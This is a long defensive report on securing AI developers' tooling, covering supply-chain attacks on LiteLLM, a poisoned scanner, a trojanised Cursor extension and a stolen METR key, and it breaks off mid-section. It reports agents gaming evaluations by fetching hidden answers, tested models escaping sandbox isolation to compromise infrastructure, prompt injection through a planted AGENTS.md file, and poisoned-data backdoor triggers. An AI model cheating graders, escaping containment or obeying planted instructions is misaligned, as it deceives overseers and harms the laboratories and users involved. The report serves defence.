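# Securing the tools that AI developers use to inspect, evaluate and build models

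## The tools, what they can reach and who attacks them

Developer tooling is the software an AI laboratory uses to build, inspect and evaluate its models. It includes code editors, packages that programmers install from public registries, debuggers, servers that pass requests on to models, and programs that test models and score the results. Many of these programs run other people's code, and many hold access keys. Some produce the scores a laboratory uses to decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

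All this makes the tools attractive to attackers who cannot reach a laboratory directly. A supply chain attack reaches its victims through software or a service they already trust. For example, an attacker might alter a package and wait for programmers to install the next version. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues at the research organisation RAND consulted twenty specialists for *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026). The specialists rated software supply chain attacks as feasible even for amateurs, because most AI development relies on open-source software that is easy to exploit. The study concerns the theft of research know-how and mentions tampering only briefly, so its ratings apply more to stolen secrets than to falsified results.

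### The path of one evaluation

A researcher testing whether a new model can break into computer systems might write her tests in Microsoft's Visual Studio Code, using an editor full of extensions (add-ons) that she has installed over the years. According to *Extension runtime security*, a page of the editor's documentation, extensions run with the same permissions as the editor, so they can read and write files, make network requests and start other programs. An extension meant only to colour text could therefore copy an access key from a settings file or change a line of the test she is writing.

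Her editor may also contain an AI coding agent. Programmers build such agents with an agent development kit, a library or program for making agents that call tools, run commands and edit files. Visual Studio Code's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* warns that an agent acts with whatever access its session has. It adds that once the researcher marks a project folder as trusted, the folder's configuration can start tool servers (programs that give a model tools such as a command line) without further approval from her. When she runs the evaluation, she assumes, without checking, that the files on her disk are the ones she wrote.

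Next, the researcher installs packages. A typical example is *Inspect*, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source framework for testing models. Its documentation gives three setup commands. The first fetches Inspect from PyPI, the public registry of Python packages, and the second fetches the model provider's library. The third stores an API key, the secret that lets a program call the model, in an environment variable, which programs started from that session inherit. Any package that the evaluation loads can read the key, because its code runs in the same process with the researcher's permissions.

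She will rarely read the code of these packages or of the packages they depend on. She relies instead on each package's release pipeline, the automated system that turns source code into a published package or image. An attacker who controls the pipeline can make the published package differ from the source that reviewers see. Provenance, a record of the source, build system and steps that produced a piece of software, helps her detect the difference. It usually comes as an attestation, a signed statement about the software. A public framework called SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades protection against tampering with source code and builds.

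Then she loads a model file, which may be the laboratory's new model or a public one for comparison. Some models on public hubs come with Python files that the loader runs, even though loading looks like opening a document. Romel (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, examined such hubs, including Hugging Face, and found widespread reliance on unsafe defaults and persistent confusion among developers about the implications. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports six previously unknown flaws, each of which let a malicious model file run code the attacker chose. It also finds that security terms in documentation strongly shape how safe users feel, regardless of what the tool does.

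A remote code execution flaw lets an outsider run commands on someone else's machine. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number identifies a publicly known flaw in a shared catalogue. A CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) score rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10, based on how easily an attacker could exploit it and how much damage would follow. If a model loads incorrectly and no one notices, the researcher may test something other than the model the laboratory means to release.

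She now starts the evaluation harness, the program that gives the model its test tasks, collects its answers and computes its score. A test in Inspect consists of a dataset of questions with reference answers, a solver that obtains an answer to each question, and a scorer, or grader, that decides whether each answer passes. Inspect can load the dataset from Hugging Face when the test starts, so anyone who can change the copy there can change the test. The harness has the questions, the reference answers, the key and the record of everything the model wrote. A small change to the harness could drop failed samples or give the model extra attempts, and the result would still look normal.

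In the simplest setup, the harness calls the model's provider directly. Larger teams often put a model gateway in between, a server that forwards requests to several models and holds the keys for them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* lists a way to manage and audit calls to model providers among the requirements for evaluation at scale. A gateway handles the full text of every prompt and response and could change either. It also selects which model receives each request, and the harness cannot independently verify which model wrote the reply.

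Because this test is about breaking into systems, the model needs a computer to work on. The researcher gives it a sandbox, an isolated environment for running untrusted code or an AI agent. In an example from Inspect's documentation, the model gets a command line inside a sandbox and up to three attempts to find a hidden string of text, the flag. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, a post by the UK AI Security Institute, explains that the harness stays outside the sandbox and sends in commands at the model's request. The post classifies isolation by which tools the model may use, how strongly the sandbox separates it from the host machine, and what it can reach over the network. The output of each command returns to the harness, and the institute is already considering the possibility that agents in a sandbox will try to reach the harness's own code through injection attacks, in which hostile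 input is mistaken for instructions.

The grader turns all this into a score. For the flag exercise, it only checks whether the submitted answer contains the right string, not how the model got it. For free-text answers, Inspect has a model compare the answer with the reference. By default, this is the model under test, but the researcher can avoid this by naming another model with a command-line option.

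She reads the results in a log viewer, a simple kind of inspector. Inspectors are debugging tools that show what a model, a tool server or a training run is doing, and they can often start processes. Even opening a results file can be dangerous. Inspect's command for re-scoring an old run used to import a scorer file named in the log. Importing a Python file runs it, so whoever wrote the log could influence what code ran. The UK AI Security Institute has since changed the command so that it prints what it loads from the log and no longer imports the file.

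The laboratory's managers receive the results of an evaluation as one or a few numbers. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI runs a set of evaluations before deployment and compares the results with performance levels that it fixed in advance. A result that reaches one of these levels indicates that the model may have crossed a capability threshold. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI does not deploy the model without further safeguards. The company also weighs expert testing and outside evaluations. But some of its own evaluations help to rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, and a falsely low score on one of those might lead the company to stop investigating too soon.

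### What an attacker stands to gain

A trust boundary separates what an attacker may control from what the attacker must not control. Where to draw it on this path depends on which harm the laboratory wants to prevent.

The most obvious harm is the theft of keys or model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. In March 2026 an attacker stole a key from METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models. One of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal rented server, and the attacker found the server and prompted an agent to reveal its key (METR, 2026). Over three weeks the attacker used up credits worth about $600,000. The key gave access only to public models. METR also holds keys to unreleased models and to models without their production safeguards, and losing one of those would have been far more serious. Weights are harder to steal. OpenAI lists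 encryption, detailed logging and approval by several people among its protections for unreleased weights, but malicious code in a tool that approved staff run may already be inside those controls.

Other attackers may want to corrupt training, which uses many of the same packages and loaders as evaluations, and sometimes the same graders. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards, a grader's verdict can serve as the reward, so the model learns to produce whatever the grader wrongly passes. Ordinary tests may not reveal the damage. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) cites research on robot-control models in which a planted trigger changes the robot's actions, but the robot still performs well on normal tasks. Attackers can also corrupt training to steal information. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe poisoned data that would make a deployed model leak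 research secrets when it encounters a trigger.

Corrupting evaluation results changes what people believe about a model without changing the model itself. Singh and colleagues distinguish this from a containment breach, in which harm escapes from the sandbox, and work out when such corruption succeeds. They grade a safety claim D by its weakest necessary evidence. If e(d) is the grade of the evidence on dimension d, such as containment or reproducibility, the claim's grade is L(D) = min e(d) over all the dimensions that the claim needs. For example, an agent may complete nearly every task in a simulated office, but if nobody has tested whether permission controls would hold on real accounts, the claim that it is safe to use on real accounts is graded "absent".

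Tampering therefore creates false assurance only if it raises the minimum strength of the evidence. An attacker has to forge or hide the weakest item and any others equally weak, because improving evidence that is already strong doesn't help. This gives some protection to a laboratory whose reviewers look for the weakest item, but where a decision rests on one headline score, one forged number is enough. Such a forgery may also go unnoticed for longer than a theft, which tends to show up eventually in a bill.

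### Who attacks

Outside attackers range from amateurs to state services, and RAND's study sorts them into five levels of capability. Those who attacked METR in May 2026 seemed to want money and may have been looking for access to frontier models. They tried stolen passwords, attempted to phish staff and scanned newly deployed services, making heavy use of AI agents to automate the search for flaws. At the time, METR's public transcript viewer had a flaw that exposed unpublished evaluation data to anyone who found it. The attackers probed the vulnerable spot in passing but apparently didn't discover the flaw, which an independent security researcher reported.

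An insider with permission to edit a harness can change its grader without breaking into anything. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put insiders in the same class as cybercrime syndicates because insiders have far less money and expertise but much better access, and a robust defence against either group takes a comparable investment. METR allows only the researchers evaluating a model to generate or see its output, and it restricts which applications and browser extensions run on staff computers. These rules mainly limit who can see what, so a researcher on the evaluation could make a subtle change to a grader without breaking any of them. A colleague would have to review the code to catch it.

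The third attacker is the model under test, which is deliberately placed inside the sandbox and instructed to be resourceful. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) treats the tested agent and any untrusted code it runs as the adversary. It counts every component involved in producing the score as something to protect, because even a correct grader gives a misleading result if the agent has influenced its inputs. In one of the paper's cases, an agent had to work out which records in a telecom dataset belonged together. The task allowed network access, so the agent could find the hidden answers in a public repository without bypassing any barrier. It put them into the required format and received full marks.

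Zheng and colleagues drew 456 runs from more than 31,000 public ones, and human reviewers found at least one episode of this kind of cheating in 69% of them. The sample includes exploits that researchers had deliberately provoked, so the figure doesn't estimate how often agents cheat in general. It does show that the behaviour is common enough to plan for, whether or not one credits the model with intent. The consequences can also extend well beyond a score. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal cybersecurity evaluations in which models with reduced safeguards got around the controls meant to isolate them. The models compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems, though nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

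### Why development environments are often the weaker side

The evidence that research environments have weaker protection than products comes from incidents and studies of single tools, not from a direct comparison. The METR theft is one example. The researcher had meant the server to be reachable from the internet behind a Google login. But AI had written the application with little human checking, and the code contained a fail-open error, meaning that a fault in the login check let everyone in. A safer design refuses all access when the check fails. The server was open for several days before METR found out.

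The illicit use then went unnoticed because it resembled research. METR's staff were used to huge numbers of model calls and to spurious error messages, and the credits were free, so no spending limit applied. METR has since added spending alerts where it can, tightened its rules on keeping credentials on outside machines, and formalised a security review for any application that a researcher puts online. Companies commonly require such a review before launching a product.

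Tools that make sense on one person's machine also tend to end up on shared networks or the internet. Jupyter notebooks, in which researchers write and run code in a web browser, are an example. *Exploring the Jupyter Ecosystem* (2025) finds that some changes to the notebook software deliberately relax security for convenience, for instance by suppressing warnings about encryption on single-user servers. That is reasonable on a laptop, but many organisations run notebook servers on corporate networks or in the cloud. Tool servers for AI agents have also been exposed to the internet. *Exposed by Design* (2026) counts 687 tools that run on internet-facing servers, can execute shell commands and require no login. Individual developers set up many of these servers while experimenting, using a one-line command that gave no hint of the danger. The fix is to require authentication on each server.

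Research settings also contain the models a laboratory knows least about. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that models in development may not yet have completed their safety training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out three stages with different safeguards. Research relies on containment in a sandbox, internal deployment on close monitoring of behaviour, and external deployment on large-scale protection against misuse. Safety during the research stage therefore depends heavily on the tooling.

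Tighter protection can make researchers' work harder, which is one reason laboratories hesitate to adopt it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judge that basic measures inconvenience researchers little, that the restrictions become noticeable at the middle of their five security levels, and that the top two levels are likely to reshape how an organisation works. METR keeps restrictions light for staff who handle only public models and saves its strictest controls for sensitive material. This is sensible as long as the two kinds of data stay separate, but the database behind METR's transcript viewer, which was supposed to hold results from non-sensitive models only, accidentally contained some from sensitive ones too.

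## Packages and the pipelines that release them

### How installing a package runs other people's code

A researcher can install Inspect with one short command. The installer, usually pip or the newer uv, finds the latest version on PyPI, downloads an archive and unpacks it into Python's library folder. It then reads the archive's list of dependencies, the other packages Inspect needs, and installs those and their own dependencies in the same way, so a researcher who chose one package may end up with dozens.

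Any package a developer installs can run code on her machine. If the package arrives as source code, pip runs its build script during installation. If it arrives ready-built, pip only copies the files, and the code runs when a program imports it. Each time Python starts, it also looks in the library folder for files ending in ".pth" and executes certain lines in them. Developers use these files for harmless jobs, such as telling Python where else to look for code, but a malicious one runs whenever anyone starts a Python program in that installation, even one that doesn't use the package. Starting Python with this feature switched off also stops it from finding most installed packages, so the practical remedy is to keep the malicious package off the machine.

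Indirect dependencies multiply the number of strangers whose accounts have to stay secure. If, for illustration, each package had a 0.1% chance of being compromised in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one compromise among n installed packages would be 1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ, or about 18% for 200 packages. Real compromises aren't independent, though. PyPI's *Incident Report*, on two attacks of March 2026, describes a cycle in which malware steals publishing tokens from developers' machines and the attackers use those tokens to plant malware in more packages.

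A publishing token is a secret that lets its holder upload new versions of a package. Large projects tend to give this token to their release pipeline. When the developers decide a version is ready, the pipeline fetches the source code from a hosting site such as GitHub, runs tests and security scans, builds the package and uploads it to PyPI. Any program the pipeline runs alongside the token may be able to read it. The package's trust boundary therefore has to include every scanner and helper program in its pipeline, many of which come from other projects with their own pipelines.

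### March 2026: a poisoned scanner

LiteLLM is a Python package that gives programs a single way to call many companies' models, and it can also run as a model gateway. People install it 15 to 20 million times a week, many of them only because an agent framework or tool server depends on it.

LiteLLM's pipeline used Trivy, an open-source scanner that checks software for known flaws. On 19 March 2026, a group known as TeamPCP used one of the Trivy project's service accounts to publish a malicious version of the scanner, 0.69.4. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* reports that the attackers also changed 75 of the 76 version tags of trivy-action, the component that runs Trivy inside GitHub's automated workflows. A tag is a label, such as a version number, that points to a particular state of the source code. GitHub lets a project's maintainers move tags, and Snyk's *How a Poisoned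 Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* explains that the attackers pointed them at the malicious release, which collected credentials. A pipeline that had used the same version of trivy-action for months could therefore receive different code under the same tag.

Identifying a tool by a label that somebody else can move is a design error. PyPI recommends identifying it instead by its commit hash, a fingerprint calculated from the code itself. A pipeline that did so would have kept running the old version of trivy-action, although it would also have needed to specify a fixed version of the scanner that trivy-action downloads.

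The malicious scanner exposed LiteLLM's publishing token. On 24 March the attackers used the token to upload versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's pipeline. They left the source code on GitHub untouched, so a reviewer reading it would have found nothing wrong. Comparing the published archive with the source would have revealed the change, and LiteLLM later audited its earlier releases this way.

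HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that the malicious code in LiteLLM 1.82.7 ran when a program imported the gateway module. Version 1.82.8 added a ".pth" file that ran the code whenever Python started. PyPI's report describes the malware more loosely as running on installation. The code looked for environment variables (where Inspect users keep their API keys), login keys for other servers, cloud credentials and database passwords, then encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address resembling LiteLLM's own.

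The attackers made a mistake that helped expose them, and without it their malware might have lasted longer. Their startup file launched a second Python process, which read the same file and launched a third, and so on. A developer named McMahon noticed when his machine ran out of memory. He traced the problem to the LiteLLM package he had just installed and published his findings, which spread through programmers' forums within the hour, as Snyk recounts.

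Accounts differ on how long the two versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, starting at 10:39 UTC. PyPI gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, when the registry stops people installing a package while its staff investigate. PyPI's figure is the better one to use because PyPI received the uploads and imposed the quarantine. The first user report came after 1 hour 19 minutes, and PyPI's staff acted 1 hour 12 minutes later. The difference matters to anyone checking old records, because an installation at noon UTC falls outside the shorter window but inside the longer one. LiteLLM is more cautious elsewhere in its notice, where it asks everyone who installed the package before 16:00 UTC to check.

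The malicious versions received more than 119,000 downloads during those two and a half hours. At LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700 installations a minute, PyPI would have expected roughly 258,000 downloads of all versions in that time. Comparing the two figures, PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of installations take whatever version is newest. Download counts are a poor measure of how many people were affected, because one automated system may install the same package many times a day, but the estimate still describes how people install software.

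The stolen credentials caused trouble for months. In August, *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that the malicious versions may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations and hundreds of thousands of automated pipelines. These figures are for possible exposure, not confirmed break-ins, although TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* reported that a large quantity of data had appeared online. The Trivy compromise also led to malicious versions of telnyx, a package for calling a telecommunications service. These versions stayed on PyPI for 3 hours and 42 minutes.

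*April townhall updates*, by Dholakia and Jaffer, describes how LiteLLM rebuilt its pipeline. The project moved to separate environments for separate stages of the work, so that one compromised step no longer gives access to everything. It also set out to reduce the number of secrets in the pipeline. It adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishers, which replaces the permanent publishing token with a short-lived one that PyPI issues for a single release. With this in place, a poisoned scanner would have had no permanent token to steal.

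### October 2026: a key nobody revoked

The second attack began with a mistake on 27 May, when a LiteLLM developer published a configuration file in a public GitHub repository. The file contained the master key to the company's own installation of the LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental system for running AI coding agents. Staff noticed quickly, overwrote the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but they never revoked the master key, as Jensen and Wang (2026) acknowledge in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*. Overwriting a public file does little good on its own, because someone may already have copied it.

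On 10 October, 136 days later, an attacker used the key to enter the platform. The platform's agents needed a GitHub token to propose changes to LiteLLM's code. Whoever set this up had given them one that belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and had no limits on its use. The attacker took it and gained control of every repository. GitHub normally asks an owner to confirm sensitive actions with a second login step, but it doesn't require this for the kind of token the attacker held, which it issues after the owner has passed that step. A service account that could only propose changes to a few repositories would have worked equally well for the agents and given the attacker far less access.

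That evening the attacker created temporary branches in two of LiteLLM's repositories and used them to run automated jobs that sent out any secrets they could reach. These included the GitHub tokens of two engineers with maintainer rights. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) places the theft between 22:11 and 22:12 UTC and reports that the attacker deleted the records of both runs minutes later. Jensen and Wang found that in LiteLLM's other internal systems the attacker looked mainly for keys to AI models.

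The attacker then waited eleven days. On 21 October, between 10:08 and 11:08 UTC, they changed the release pipeline to take its source code from a repository called "Berri-AI/litellm" instead of the genuine "BerriAI/litellm". BerriAI is the name of LiteLLM's organisation on GitHub, and the added hyphen is easy to miss. The attacker had first tried to pass this off as a normal change, but the repository's tight restrictions on approvals blocked it. They got around the restrictions with the owner's token, since an owner can switch them off.

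LiteLLM also normally requires an authorised engineer to start a release and a special account to approve it, and that account can be used only from a physical device in the company's office. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed the rule to let any two engineers release a version together, because it was publishing fixes more often than usual. The attacker started the release with one engineer's token and approved it with the other's. Jensen and Wang point out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule anyway, and they suspect that the attacker used the engineers' tokens to leave a less conspicuous trail. Relaxing the rule may therefore have only made the attack harder to notice. An approval requirement that the organisation's owner couldn't switch off would have been a real obstacle.

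Version 1.107.0 reached PyPI at about 11:40 UTC, and container images (ready-to-run copies of the gateway) followed at 11:46. A researcher at the security company Upwind reported the attack at 12:06. LiteLLM's staff learned of it shortly before 13:00, and PyPI quarantined the release at 13:23. The last of the malicious images was gone by 14:20, after LiteLLM had woken the people with access to its image registry. The quarantine came 147 days after the leak in May, but users could have found a malicious package only in the last hour and three-quarters of that time.

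Like its predecessor, the malware ran every time Python started. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, found one program that stole credentials and another that let the attacker back into the machine later. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, cites the security company Wiz's estimate of about 49,000 downloads. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models the credentials gave access to. Criminals use such access to run models at the victim's expense, much as the person who stole METR's key did. When Martin's report was published in late October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

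In March the attackers bypassed LiteLLM's release pipeline, and LiteLLM responded by strengthening it. Those reforms didn't stop the October attack because, as LiteLLM puts it, the company's "own release pipeline built, signed and published" the malicious version. Short-lived publishing tokens don't help when the attacker controls the system that requests them. The release also had a valid signature, though a provenance check might have flagged it if the record had named the lookalike repository.

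Assurances that a container image is safe can become outdated within months. In March, LiteLLM told users that its official image was safe because the build used fixed versions of its dependencies. In October, the attacker replaced the image itself, along with general-purpose tags such as "latest" and "main-stable". A team that relied on the official image, following the March advice, would have received the malware.

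### Other packages, other ways in

Attackers have targeted other AI packages besides LiteLLM. In December 2022 an attacker uploaded a package to PyPI called torchtriton, the name of a component that the machine-learning library PyTorch kept on its own server. People who used pip to install PyTorch's test builds got the attacker's package instead. In December 2024 attackers used a specially written branch name to run commands in the release pipeline of Ultralytics, a popular image-recognition library. The resulting official releases mined cryptocurrency on users' machines.

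On 11 May 2026, Aikido Security discovered a campaign that had planted malicious versions of more than 170 packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript, and two packages on PyPI. One of the PyPI packages was version 2.4.6 of mistralai, the library that the AI company Mistral provides for calling its models. The malicious code ran when a program imported the library, as an evaluation of a Mistral model might do. LiteLLM was unaffected because it sends requests to Mistral directly over the web, without loading the library. Writing such requests by hand means more code to maintain, but it can be worthwhile for an evaluation team that needs only one or two functions from a library, because it removes a dependency.

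### Pinned versions and private mirrors

The oldest defence is to decide in advance exactly what to install. A pin fixes a package at one version, so the installer ignores newer ones. A lock file pins every package in the installation, including indirect dependencies, and records a hash for each archive. The hash is a number computed from the archive's contents, and changing even one byte produces a different number. The installer recomputes the hash after each download and stops if it doesn't match the recorded one. PyPI warns that the command "pip freeze", a common shortcut, doesn't produce a proper lock file because it records only names and version numbers.

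Locking works well against the way most people were compromised in March. A system with LiteLLM 1.82.6 in its lock file would have kept installing 1.82.6 throughout the attack. But locking gives no protection when somebody updates the lock file. A team that did so at noon on 24 March could have recorded the hash of a malicious archive, which would then have passed every later hash check. Teams have to update, because a locked package receives no security fixes.

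The same method works for pipelines and containers. A team can specify each tool in a workflow by its commit hash, and each container image on a server by its digest, which is a hash of the image. When the attacker moved LiteLLM's "main-stable" tag in October, a team that had specified the image by digest would have been unaffected.

A private mirror lets a laboratory's security staff decide which package versions all its machines can install. The laboratory runs its own copy of the parts of PyPI it needs and configures its machines to install only from there. Staff can scan each version before admitting it. They can also reserve the names of internal packages, which closes the route that the torchtriton attacker took. After an attack, they can use the mirror's logs to find within minutes which machines downloaded the bad version, which might otherwise take days of searching through laptops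 and build records.

Many package mirrors fetch whatever a user requests and keep a copy. Such a mirror may keep serving a malicious package after PyPI has quarantined the original, until somebody deletes the copy. It is convenient and provides a useful log, but it adds little protection. It is also one more server to defend. Machines with no other outside connection are often allowed to reach the mirror, so whatever is running on them may be able to get out through it, as happened with a package mirror in OpenAI's July 2026 incident. Researchers will accept a mirror if new packages arrive promptly, but if approval takes weeks, some will find a way to install from PyPI directly.

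### Waiting before installing new releases

A dependency cooldown makes the installer ignore any version published to the registry less than a set time ago, to give other people time to find any malware first. PyPI uses three days as its example. Both pip and uv can apply a cooldown, and PyPI advises setting it once for the whole machine so that nobody has to remember it.

The table gives the times for the March and October attacks, which indicate how long a wait would have been enough. The figures come from PyPI and The Hacker News.

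| Malicious release | Publication to first report | Publication to removal |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 on PyPI, March | 1 h 19 min | 2 h 32 min |
| telnyx on PyPI, March | 1 h 45 min | 3 h 42 min |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI, October | about 26 min | about 1 h 43 min |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0 container images, October | about 20 min | 2 h 34 min |

With a three-day wait, a researcher's installer would have refused version 1.107.0 until late morning UTC on 24 October. PyPI had quarantined it by 13:23 on the 21st, so the wait was about forty times longer than necessary. A one-day wait would have been several times longer than needed in every case in the table. Waiting is also one of the few defences available to a user that would have worked against the October attack whether the attacker came through the pipeline or around it, and whether or not the signature was valid.

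A waiting period in pip has no effect on a server that downloads a ready-made container image, so teams that run LiteLLM as a gateway need a comparable rule for images. A wait based on version numbers also would not have protected LiteLLM from the Trivy attack. The attackers moved old tags to new code, so a version that looked months old might have been minutes old, and LiteLLM would have had to pin Trivy by hash instead.

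A waiting period also relies on someone else finding the malware before it ends. If every user waited three days, the malware might go unnoticed until the fourth. The October attack gives some reason for optimism, since a security researcher reported it within half an hour, and security companies examine new releases as a business. The March attack is less reassuring, because one of the early discoveries came about through a programming error in the malware. An attacker targeting a particular laboratory could write code that stays idle everywhere else, and it might well go undetected for three days, or even thirty. We can learn little about this risk from LiteLLM, because both attackers wanted as many credentials as possible and so made little effort to hide.

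Security teams' most common objection to waiting is that it delays urgent fixes. A new release may contain malware, but it may also repair a flaw that attackers are about to use. AI has strengthened this objection because anyone can now ask a model to compare the code before and after a fix and work out what was wrong. LiteLLM (2026) now assumes that attacks begin when a fix is published, rather than with the official security notice, as they used to. If so, a laboratory that waits three days to install a fix remains vulnerable for three days after attacks begin.

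LiteLLM's own answer was to distribute a fix privately before publishing it. On 6 October it finished fixing a critical flaw in the version of its gateway that it sells to companies. It gave those customers immediate access to the fix through a private registry and published it to everyone on 27 October. Even with three weeks' notice, reaching customers proved harder than building the registry, and LiteLLM delayed publication by a week because some had still not installed the fix. Engineers had to build and test each release twice, in the same month that LiteLLM was issuing an unusual number of fixes for older versions. Hurrying also weakened security, because the company loosened its approval rule to speed up those releases, and the attacker took advantage of the change days later.

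For a customer who had missed the private release, a rigid three-day wait would have blocked the fix until 30 October. Waiting periods should therefore allow exceptions for security fixes, as common tools already do. Dependabot and Renovate, two programs that propose updates automatically, skip the wait for these fixes by default, and pip and uv let users override it manually. Because an attacker could try to have a malicious release treated as urgent, the exception should depend on a security notice reviewed by somebody outside the project. The project's own release notes are not enough, since an attacker with an owner's token can write anything in them. The exception should also cover only one named version and keep the rest of the installation locked. Otherwise, the urgent fix may bring in a brand-new dependency that nobody has examined.

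The risk of delaying an update depends on where the software runs. A gateway that accepts connections from the internet may come under attack within hours of a fix appearing, so its operators should install the fix at once or take the gateway offline until they can. The same package is much harder for an attacker to reach on a researcher's laptop or in a training job that accepts no outside connections, but a malicious release installed there would have access to API keys and unpublished evaluation results. Waiting a few days to update adds little risk on such machines, which run most of a laboratory's research tooling.

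## Code editors, extensions and agent development kits

Researchers install editor extensions much as they install packages, from a registry usually called a marketplace. An extension may update itself whenever a new version appears, and it runs for as long as the editor is open, which for many researchers is all day.

### What extensions and agents can do on a machine

An extension shares the editor's permissions, so it can open files outside the current project. These include the private keys that the researcher uses to log in to other servers, the files where cloud tools save credentials, and the results of past evaluations. The extension can also use her access without reading any secrets. If she has logged in to GitHub from the command line, it can usually push code to her repositories. Its network connections come from her machine, so it may reach internal servers that refuse outside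 connections.

A coding agent can do all of this too. It sends a model the researcher's request, file contents and the output of earlier commands, then carries out the action the model proposes. Many agents ask permission before certain actions or run commands in a sandbox, but users can often turn these protections off. An attacker can alter the agent's program, as with any extension, or leave text where the agent will read it.

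### The Cursor marketplace attack of 29 October 2026

Cursor is an AI code editor built on Visual Studio Code. Its marketplace takes extensions from Open VSX, a public registry that the Eclipse Foundation maintains, and delivers them to users from a cache. In October 2026 an attacker replaced a popular extension in that cache, after a series of thefts that began at another company.

That company was Fireworks AI, which provides more than 10,000 customers with systems for running and training models. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes two intrusions there. Fireworks discovered the first on 6 October. In the second, criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted the company's research machines and used it to reach those machines a day later. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) adds that the first intrusion exposed secrets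 stored for a few customers' evaluation jobs. The attackers also accessed unfinished model weights.

Fireworks also exposed an access key that Cursor had issued to it. According to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, the key gave read-only access to an online storage area through which Cursor shared data with Fireworks. The storage held traces of coding agents, mostly from 2025, that Cursor had permission to use for training models. A trace records an agent's session, so it can include any password or key that appeared during the session. A small number of these traces contained credentials that nobody had removed.

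Cursor estimates that fewer than 0.01% of its customers had API credentials exposed, but the attacker needed only a few working credentials to get into some of the online services that Cursor's own staff used. There, the attacker found archived source code, customer support emails and more credentials, some of which users had sent to the support team.

Cursor's monitoring detected the intrusion, and staff deactivated the Fireworks key and began replacing credentials. Cursor says this happened before the marketplace attack but gives no date. If that order is right, the attacker still held at least one working credential after the clean-up began.

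On 29 October the attacker used a stolen credential to put altered copies of the extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, directly into the marketplace cache. Rojas (2026) notes in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* that the copies carried the extension's genuine identifier, so users saw no unfamiliar name. The attacker never altered the original on Open VSX, and Microsoft's own marketplace was unaffected. Open VSX scans extensions at publication, as the Eclipse Foundation announced in *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (2025), but the attacker added the malicious files later, in the cache.

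A cache that delivers whatever file it holds has a design error. To fix this, the editor should compare each download with a hash or signature from the original registry and refuse any file that doesn't match. The hash or signature has to come from a source that someone with access to the cache cannot change.

The altered extension was available from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time, or just over 11 hours. That is more than six times as long as the malicious LiteLLM package had stayed on PyPI eight days earlier. At most 5,000 users requested the affected versions, and the attack may have worked on far fewer machines. Cursor's first notice listed only version 2.1.313. The company later added 2.1.312, so anyone who had checked only for 2.1.313 needed to check again.

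The Hacker News' *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (2026) describes 66 malicious lines inserted ahead of the extension's genuine code. After the editor started, these lines added the attacker's key to the list of keys the machine accepts for SSH, the usual way of logging in to a computer remotely. They then tried to switch on the machine's SSH service and open a connection to the attacker's server, through which the attacker could log in. They also sent the attacker a description of the machine, including the names of up to 40 environment variables that looked like secrets. The names alone show which cloud providers and types of credential the machine uses.

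Removing the extension didn't clean the machine, because the malicious code had already installed scripts outside it. The operating system started these scripts automatically, and they retried the connection about once a minute. The attacker's key also stayed on the list of accepted keys. Cursor's *Security notice* therefore asks users to delete the key and the scripts, stop any running connection and consider rebuilding the machine. It also asks them to replace their credentials from a different, trusted machine, since malware on the infected one could steal the replacements.

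The damage was limited on most machines because switching on the SSH service requires administrator rights, which the extension normally lacked, and because errors in the attacker's code made this step fail. Cursor also had a hosting provider shut down the attacker's server. Much of this was luck, since a researcher who already had the SSH service running, as many do to reach a desktop from home, may not have been protected by the need for administrator rights. An attacker who only copied the values of the environment variables would not have needed those rights.

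Cursor has since replaced the credentials across its internal systems and now scans its code and some other internal data for secrets. Where service providers allow it, the company also restricts the network locations from which a credential works. If the Fireworks key had been restricted this way, an outsider could have used it only from inside Fireworks' network. Laboratories keep similar records of agent sessions, often for years and in shared storage. They should remove secrets as the agent writes the record, and protect the stored records as carefully as keys, because the removal step will miss some secrets.

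### Instructions planted for coding agents

On 22 October, a week before the marketplace attack, Forever Security, which sells monitoring for AI agents, described an attack that did not require altering any program. *Markdown Is the New Executable* recounts how the company stopped a customer's agent from installing function-color, a malicious npm package. The agent was following AGENTS.md, a text file in the machine's Downloads folder, and nobody knew how the file had got there.

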